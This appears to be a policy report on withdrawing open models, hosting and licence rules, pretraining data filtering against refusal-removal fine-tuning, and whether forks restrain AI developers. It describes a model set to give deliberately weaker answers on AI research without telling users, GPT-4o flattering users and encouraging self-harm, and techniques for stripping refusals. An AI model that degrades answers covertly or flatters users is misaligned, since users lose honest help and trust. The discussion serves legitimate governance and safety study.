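A developer can also stop offering a model. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that the researchers had forgotten to test it for toxicity (offensive or harmful output), as Microsoft required before a release.

Within a few hours, before Microsoft took WizardLM-2 down, several users had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again elsewhere, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had already put it online. OctoAI then ran the kind of check that the model's makers had missed and published its findings in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Users had kept the model in circulation before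 its developer knew how safe it was, though nobody had removed a safeguard from it.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can produce a 90-minute conversation between four voices. On 5 September, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) announced that the company had removed the code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The company gave no examples, but the same page warns that realistic speech can help with impersonation and fraud.

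The first version of Microsoft's announcement, preserved in a copy of the repository, said the repository would stay disabled until Microsoft was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that standard for a model that people have already downloaded, and the sentence no longer appears on Microsoft's page.

Volunteers had made a backup by 4 September. One Hugging Face user who uploaded a copy of *VibeVoice* thanks another for the re-upload it came from, so Microsoft would have had to trace copies of copies. The withdrawal was also incomplete, since the documentation for *VibeVoice-TTS* marks the larger model as disabled but still links to a download of the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter one.

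Anthropic could demand the removal of Claude Code's source because it had never licensed anyone to share it. Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice under permissive licences that allow copying, so it had no obvious copyright claim against people who re-uploaded them.

A company can withdraw a model much more effectively if the model stays on its servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for everyone who used the model through OpenAI. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

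Deleting the official copy of an open-weight model probably still reduces casual use, because some people won't look for an unofficial copy or won't trust one they find. But people who were already misusing VibeVoice still had the files.

### What hosting sites forbid

Hosting sites can remove a model or program without making a copyright claim. GitHub prohibits projects that promote using synthetic media tools to make sexual images of people without their consent. Hugging Face bans sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Neither site has a general ban on removing a model's refusals, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models advertised in their names or descriptions as having had their refusals removed.

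A hosting site could reasonably ban models meant for particular harms rather than all models with refusals removed, because the broader ban would also cover models such as R1 1776. But the site would then have to judge what a model is for, usually from the uploader's description.

Reporters have found plenty of prohibited material after sites acted against it. In January 2025, WIRED found more than a dozen programs on GitHub that people used to make nonconsensual explicit images, despite an earlier crackdown. That July, 404 Media reported that after Civitai banned image models of real people, users moved much of the collection, over 5,000 models, to Hugging Face.

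Uploaders can also avoid attention by choosing a generic name. OctoAI told its customers that it was hosting WizardLM-2 but listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep changing the model behind that name. An uploader who wanted to hide a model could use a similar name without disclosing what the model was. A site could compare a model's weights with those of banned models, but this takes more work than a keyword search, and further training changes the weights.

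Removal still has some use despite these failures. Because downloads of altered language models are so concentrated, Hugging Face could make such models much harder to find by acting against a few dozen accounts. That might keep a teenager who had vaguely heard of "nudifier" models from finding one, though people who knew what they wanted would still find it elsewhere.

### Licences and statutes

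A model's licence can impose conditions that still apply when the model is copied to another site. The licence for the first Stable Diffusion forbids uses such as exploiting children and harassing people, and anyone who shares a changed version must pass these restrictions on. The licence doesn't require users to keep the filter. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits any attempt to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures.

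To enforce such a condition, the developer has to find out who broke it and persuade a hosting site or a court to act. Uploaders are often anonymous and may live in another country. There seems to be no public case of a developer suing someone for removing a model's refusals. Many popular models have no such condition, including DeepSeek's R1, which has the permissive MIT licence, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has the Apache 2.0 licence.

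California has gone further by making some developers enforce their licences. SB 942, the state's AI Transparency Act, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems generate, so that software can identify the material as AI-made. If a company licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep this labelling ability. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled it, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

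This rule protects only the label, so a licensee could make an image generator produce pictures that the developer had blocked and still comply, as long as the pictures carried the label. SB 942 doesn't cover text. It works best when a business licenses a system under its own name, because the developer knows who the customer is and the customer has something to lose. If the weights are public, the developer may never discover the change, and revoking the licence doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded. It is also unclear how a developer could revoke an Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright grant as irrevocable.

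AB 853, which amended SB 942 in 2025, postponed these duties from January to August 2026 and added one for sites that offer models for download. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't add the required labels. This may matter more than the revocation rule, since a few large sites are much easier to supervise than everyone who downloads from them. But the rule applies only to sites that know a system doesn't comply, so a site could avoid it by not checking.

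The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the law.

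The threshold exempts small developers who adapt a model for a local language or a hospital's records. It also exempts nearly everyone who removes refusals, because this takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission used computing power as a rough measure of how much a model has changed, but it is a poor measure of changes to safeguards.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
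|---|---|---|
| California SB 942 | Large developers must revoke the licence of anyone they know has disabled hidden labels | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 853, hosting sites | Sites may not knowingly offer generative systems that don't add the labels | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers, including those who make very large modifications, must document their models | In force since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
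| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request | In force since 19 May 2026 |

The Take It Down Act regulates what people do with a model, so it applies whether the person who made an image removed a filter, used a model that never had one or found a gap in a closed service. It also gives the victim someone to complain to. But it can help only after somebody has shared the image, and it doesn't apply to harmful uses that produce no image, such as writing malware.

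### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of its training. By then its training data has already covered the subjects it is meant to refuse, and refusal training doesn't erase that information. This is why people can bring the answers back with little further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training consistently undoes existing safeguards of this type within several hundred steps (small adjustments of the model's weights), and often far fewer.

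O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed the knowledge before training began. They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons and used fairly harmless questions about it as a stand-in for truly dangerous information. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the collection.
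2. A small language model read the rest and judged whether each document was about the unwanted subject or was ordinary biology.

The second stage keeps the filter from discarding every article that mentions a pathogen. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word search caught, about 8% of the documents.

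They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. The standard multiple-choice test of this kind of biology is an imperfect measure of what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

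The filtered models did much worse on the unwanted biology than the unfiltered one, with no apparent loss in other subjects. The researchers then trained them on up to about 300 million tokens of scientific text covering the missing material, over 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood this training more than ten times as long as the best existing safeguards. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly broke a rival safeguard but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

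This last result is also useful to people who don't want to remove safeguards. A hospital that retrains a model on its own records could accidentally weaken the model's refusals, but would be unlikely to teach it about biological weapons.

Ten thousand retraining steps isn't a very high barrier. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. The fairly harmless collection they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would need rarer expertise. They didn't test how well a model would learn from a cheaper, poorer collection.

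If filtering protects a model because the removed material is hard to obtain, it should work best for scarce knowledge. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is consistent with this, since anyone who wanted to retrain the model on adult images could find millions online.

The EU's threshold would also miss retraining on the scale used in these tests. The models first learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the researchers later used to try to undo the filtering. Someone retraining the same model would need roughly 183 billion tokens to reach the threshold, which is a third of the original computing power.

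### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a scientific summary containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could therefore make up for some of what its model never learned. The danger is limited, because a person who can find the right page could also read it without the model, though a model might explain it better.

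Another technique, circuit breaking, helped with this problem. It trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, and models trained this way resisted answering even when given the summary. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood someone who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filtering also seems unable to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing an insult or agreeing to a harmful request. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Filtering out weapons-related biology would make no difference to someone who removes refusals in order to write erotica or discuss politics.

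The models in the study were also small, weaker than others of their size and not trained as chatbots. Larger models may pick up a subject from fewer documents, which would make the few that a filter misses matter more. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in their March 2026 review of the research. They conclude that filtering appears to work for whole areas of science but not for simple behaviours or very narrow topics. They also cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering worked in one model and not in another.

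Their review says that no method of this kind can stop someone from undoing a model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data, so developers can only hope to make doing so "sufficiently onerous". That could still help a lot with biological weapons, because few people have both the intent and the expertise to assemble the missing material.

Cybersecurity is a harder case because the knowledge needed to break into a computer is mostly the same as the knowledge needed to protect one. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. A model that had never read about software flaws would be of little use to an attacker, but it would also be bad at finding flaws for the people who fix them.

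## Does the possibility of forking restrain developers' defaults?

Forks could restrain developers even if few people install them. A developer who expects users to leave for a fork may abandon an unpopular change before release, or reverse it soon afterwards. Open-source programmers have long argued that this threat restrains a project's leaders. The argument is harder to apply to AI products, because few users leave and companies have also reversed changes to products that nobody could fork.

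### The threat of leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can put pressure on a company by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight if the customer could go elsewhere. But if the people who care most about quality leave first, the company loses its best critics.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested part of Hirschman's theory on tweets to large US airlines and found that people tweeted more when service got worse. In their model, customers are more likely to complain in markets with few competitors. Only a few companies make leading AI models, so one would expect a lot of public complaint. Charleux, Mione and Viseur (2024), in *Understanding Community Reactions to Change*, applied Hirschman's terms to open-source contributors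 whose projects had changed their business model.

A fork is an unusual form of exit because the people who leave can take the product with them. Karl Fogel makes the classic case for the power of forking in *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of a handbook on running open-source projects. He imagines a ruler who governs carefully because his subjects could copy the whole territory and move to the copy. Fogel argues that the possibility of a fork usually matters more than actual forks do, because a fork tends to hurt everyone and people compromise to avoid one. Nyman, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012), in *Perspectives on Code Forking and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, likewise argue that the "mere option to fork" protects a community from despotic decisions.

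Real forks have sometimes had this effect. Zhou and colleagues describe how some developers forked glibc, a library most Linux programs rely on, to create libc. Glibc's maintainers improved it to win users back, and the fork failed. However, the people Zhou and colleagues interviewed mostly no longer saw hard forks as hostile, and many forks now complement the original. If a fork does little harm to the original, threatening to start one gives users less leverage than it did when Fogel developed his argument.

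For the threat to restrain an AI developer, five things need to be true:

1. Users notice the change.
2. They have the code and the right to alter it.
3. A fork can give them what they want.
4. Enough of them would leave.
5. The developer would mind losing them.

### When it worked: the fork of Node.js

Node.js lets programmers run JavaScript outside a web browser. The cloud company Joyent owned its name and copyright, and by 2014 many contributors were unhappy with slow releases and Joyent's control. On 26 November that year, Fedor Indutny, one of the most active contributors, forked it as io.js. According to *Io.js* (2014), a first-hand account, the fork's technical committee included six of Node.js's top eight contributors, so Joyent stood to lose many of its leading contributors.

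Mikeal Rogers, who organised the fork, told Mobily in *Interview with Mikeal Rogers* that it attracted a record number of contributions within a few months. In June 2015, the two communities announced that they would merge under a neutral foundation whose members included Joyent, IBM and Microsoft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Node.js Foundation Advances Community Collaboration, Announces New Members and Ratified Technical Governance* (2015).

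io.js had a large influence on the merged project. Dolan, in *Node.js and io.js leaders are building an open, neutral Node.js Foundation*, explains that the Linux Foundation used the fork's rules to draft the new ones. A statement reproduced by InfoQ (2015) credits the io.js team with "innovating on governance". The merged code also started from io.js, and developers then went through Joyent's later changes to decide which to add, as NodeSource's *Was This Trip Really Necessary?* describes.

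It is less clear how much of this the fork caused. Joyent's chief executive had begun calling community leaders in August 2014, and an advisory board first met on 23 October, a month before Indutny's fork. Rogers and others had also already been pressing for a neutral foundation. But the talks took place under the threat of a fork. Rogers wrote in August that the contributors didn't want to release their own version but would if Joyent chose to go on alone. The case therefore fits Fogel's claim about the threat of forking quite well, even though the fork itself did not start the negotiations.

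Joyent also depended on its critics to write code, unlike most AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI employ the people who write their coding agents. OpenAI might lose some users to a fork of Codex, but it would keep most of the programmers.

### What users can notice and change

Users usually notice when something disappears from the screen. Within weeks, they complained about Claude Code's missing file names, and Remizov reported the encrypted Codex instructions eight days after OpenAI merged the change. Grok Build's uploads were harder to spot because somebody had to measure the program's network traffic to find them.

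Anthropic designed one restriction so that users would not notice it. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of its most capable class that the general public could use. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and safety, that Fable would give weaker help with developing leading AI models. A researcher who asked how to build the infrastructure for training a large model might get a deliberately worse answer. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's list of methods, which included altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal processing and retraining a small part of it.

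Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users would have had trouble telling a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. People found out because Anthropic had disclosed the policy and a blogger drew attention to the passage.

Even when many users notice a problem, they may not know what to fix. Claude Code's performance declined in the spring of 2026 after several changes that affected different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its engineers had trouble reproducing the faults, so outsiders would have struggled to write a patch for them.

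Having the code doesn't always mean having the right to change it. Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026, but the leak gave nobody a licence to publish a fork. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that it was the second such leak in just over a year. Codex users had both the code and a licence, but a fork could not recover the original instructions from OpenAI's servers. Fable users had neither, and a modified client would not have helped because the limits were in the model and on the servers.

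The first three conditions hold best for OpenClaw, openpilot and open-weight models, where people can see most of what they are changing and run the result themselves. Developers of closed models could escape the threat of forking by moving a feature from the client to the server. There is no evidence that OpenAI encrypted its instructions for that reason, but encrypting them had that effect.

### How strongly defaults hold

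Most people keep the settings they are given. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who got it unless they opted out. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

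The effect varied a lot. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear increase, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a decrease. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer choices and when people saw the default as a recommendation. Both conditions probably apply to many users of AI products, who may assume that the developer knows which display or safeguard works best.

Software users seem to trust default settings. Research Live's *New frontiers* describes an informal survey by the design expert Jared Spool, in which fewer than 5% of users had changed any setting. Those he interviewed assumed that Microsoft had chosen the settings for a reason. Programmers are probably more willing to adjust their tools, so 5% may be too low for a coding agent. But installing a fork takes more effort and trust than changing a setting.

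*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous experiment with 2,354 people who used search engines on desktop computers. The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and guided them through the change to remove the effort of switching. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group switched to Bing.

The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then gave them no further instructions. Of the Google users who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

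These results suggest that an unpopular default can survive because some users don't pay attention to it and others underestimate the alternative, having never tried it. The researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of the Google users who had switched kept Bing when they could choose freely. A better fork could similarly go almost unused because so few people have tried it. If an administrator installed it for a whole company, most of the staff might stay on it, partly because they liked it and partly because they wouldn't bother to change back.

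### What the developer stands to lose

Suppose a coding agent has a million users and its developer hides a useful list of files. If 5% of users (50,000 people) care and a tenth of those switch to something else, the developer loses 0.5% of its users (5,000 people).

These numbers are invented, but they show how a change can anger tens of thousands of people and still make commercial sense. If the simpler display kept 1% of the other 950,000 users from leaving, the developer would retain 9,500 people, almost twice as many as it lost.

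The loss could be more serious if the people who leave are valuable. If the 5,000 each paid $200 a month and everyone else paid $20, 0.5% of the users would bring in about 4.8% of the revenue. They may also cost more to serve, so the effect on profit could be smaller. Experts also influence other people's choices. If each of the 5,000 persuaded three colleagues to leave with them, the developer would lose 20,000 users, or 2%.

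Someone who installs a fork can still be a customer of the original developer. A person who runs a fork of Codex with OpenAI's models still pays OpenAI, and a driver who installs sunnypilot has usually bought a device from comma.ai. The fork may even benefit the company by keeping a customer who might otherwise have gone to a competitor.

Competitors are therefore a more direct threat to a commercial developer than forks. In replies to Cherny's Hacker News comment, posted as bcherny, users unhappy with the file count mentioned Codex and OpenCode, an open-source rival. One said they had cancelled an expensive Claude subscription and moved to Codex. Another thought programmers could switch models simply by editing a few settings, though someone else pointed out that an employer's contract might prevent that. These users could credibly threaten to leave even though they had no legal fork of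 Claude Code to use.

### Which came first?

If forks restrain developers, there should at least be cases where a developer backed down after a fork appeared. That order of events is some evidence of restraint, though it can't show what the decision-makers were worried about.

| Case | Complaint | Fork or outside alternative | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js | By July 2014 | io.js, 26 November 2014 | Talks from August 2014; merger announced in June 2015 |
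| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | November 2022 | Earlier models, already public | Looser data filter on 7 December 2022 |
| Cursor's file names | Around January 2026 | None known | Acknowledged the missing names |
| Claude Code's file names | Late January to February 2026 | claude-devtools by 18 February; first known build of patch-claude-code the same day | Changed verbose mode by about 11 February; showed the current file from 17 February |
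| OpenClaw's sandbox | Early 2026 | NanoClaw, 31 January | More sandbox options by May; still off by default in late August |
| Claude Code's performance | By early March 2026 | None known | Reversed a harmful change on 20 April |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits | 9 June 2026 | Impossible | Promised on 10 June to make them visible |
| Codex's encrypted instructions | 13 June 2026 | Remizov's fork, June | No readable copy by late July |
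| Grok Build's uploads | July 2026 | No legal fork until xAI published the code | Switched off uploads, then published the code |

Node.js is the only case in which a fork clearly came before the developer gave its critics most of what they wanted. Stability AI loosened its filter when users could go back to an earlier model, so the possibility of their leaving may have influenced the decision. But the filter had also removed too many pictures of people, which gave the company a technical reason to change it.

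Anthropic changed Claude Code's verbose mode before the first known build of patch-claude-code. In his Hacker News comment, Cherny described going back and forth with users on GitHub and releasing several rounds of changes. The second fix came a day before Sawers wrote about claude-devtools, which may have been only a few days old. Such a new tool probably had few users, so direct complaints explain Anthropic's response better than fear of losing users to it.

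The developers of OpenClaw and Codex kept their defaults even though outsiders had built working alternatives. xAI reversed its uploads before anyone could legally fork the program. These cases show that a developer can tolerate a fork, but they are too few and too different from each other to show that forks have no effect.

Cursor, another coding agent, offers a small parallel to the Claude Code dispute. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a user reported that version 2.3 no longer kept a file's name on screen after reading the file. Someone replying for Cursor agreed and thanked the user for the report, without anyone having to build an alternative first.

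### The reversal without a fork

Criticism of Claude Fable 5 began within hours of its release. It came from open-source researchers, who often criticise Anthropic, and from AI safety experts, who often support it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". A former Anthropic researcher also objected.

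About a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. When Fable detected a restricted request, it would now switch openly to the weaker Opus 4.8, as it already did for some requests about cybersecurity and biology. Programmers who used the model directly would get a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic kept the limits. Fortune (2026) describes visibility as "at least part of what they were asking for". Jeremy Howard of fast.ai had objected to the restriction itself, arguing that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

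Nobody could have forked Fable, so the threat of a fork can't explain the reversal. This weakens the case for crediting forks elsewhere. If developers reverse six out of ten changes that attract strong public criticism, whether or not anyone can fork the product, then ten disputes that also produced a fork would include about six reversals even if the forks had no effect. A list of successful campaigns with forks is therefore weak evidence that the forks caused the reversals.

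Anthropic had other reasons to act quickly. Customers could move to a rival's model, and the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. The change was also fairly easy because a visible fallback already existed. The Fable case therefore rules out forks as the cause, but the threat of customers leaving remains a possible cause.

Claude Code's decline that spring supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company explained the problem after weeks of backlash and reset every subscriber's usage limits. Complaints about Claude Code took much longer to work than complaints about Fable, perhaps because Fable's critics could point to a sentence in Anthropic's document, while Claude Code's users had only scattered bad results.

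Fogel argues that maintainers usually compromise before a fork happens, so the threat of one could still have kept some bad defaults from reaching users. This is plausible but hard to test, because a project without forks could have cautious maintainers or contented users. Internal messages in which staff rejected a change for fear of a fork would be good evidence, as would a comparison of many similar changes in products that people can and can't fork. Neither seems to exist for AI products.

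### What forks can do without many users

A fork can still influence a developer by showing that a fix works. The io.js developers wanted a better way to run the Node.js project and tried one for several months, and the merged project could adopt rules and code that people were already using. Remizov's fork similarly gives OpenAI a working design for a readable record. The number of people using the fork hardly matters for this purpose.

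Forks also help people whose needs differ from the majority's. In the invented example, the developer might reasonably choose the default that suits 950,000 users, while a fork or patch serves some of the other 50,000. A programmer who checks every file the agent opens gets the list of files back without showing it to everyone else. This is probably the strongest case for forks of coding agents, because the developer can keep its default and only has to leave the fork alone.

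A fork can also reveal demand. Patches take effort to install and repair, so even a few people doing this shows that some users want the feature badly. NanoClaw's popularity gave other developers evidence that people would choose an agent with more restrictions.

A fork can quiet the complaints that might have changed the default, much as Hirschman worried about critics who leave. If the most attentive users of a coding agent all install a patch, they have less reason to keep pressing the developer, and the remaining users may not know what they are missing. People who build forks can avoid this by continuing to ask for the change upstream, as Remizov did.

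### Pressure to weaken safeguards

Users can put the same pressure on a developer to remove a safeguard. Stability AI's looser filter is a mild example, since it still excluded adult content. A developer that fears losing users to models without refusals might train its next model to refuse less. That would be an improvement if it removed only mistaken refusals, but harmful if it also weakened refusals that prevent fraud.

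The Fable reversal involved a milder version of this conflict. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. Making the limits visible meant that Anthropic might block more harmless requests while it improved its detection. The critics' win was valuable because users should know when a safeguard is limiting a model's answers, but it also let people trying to get around the restriction know when they had triggered it.

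Whether the possibility of forking pushes developers to keep or remove a safety feature depends partly on whom the feature protects. Users have a reason to demand features that protect them, such as a list of files or a sandbox. Users who dislike a filter against fake sexual images can switch to a fork without it, but the person depicted has no subscription to cancel and would not be protected by installing a fork that keeps the filter.

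Formal rules matter more for people in that position. *Governance without rules*, an article on open-source projects, contrasts these projects with bodies that set technical standards. An open-source project can manage with few formal protections because dissatisfied members can take the work elsewhere. The article argues that if people can't move the work, the body in charge has to be open and balanced. By the same reasoning, a company can leave the choice of display to its users and their forks, but it needs some other way to hear from people its users might harm.
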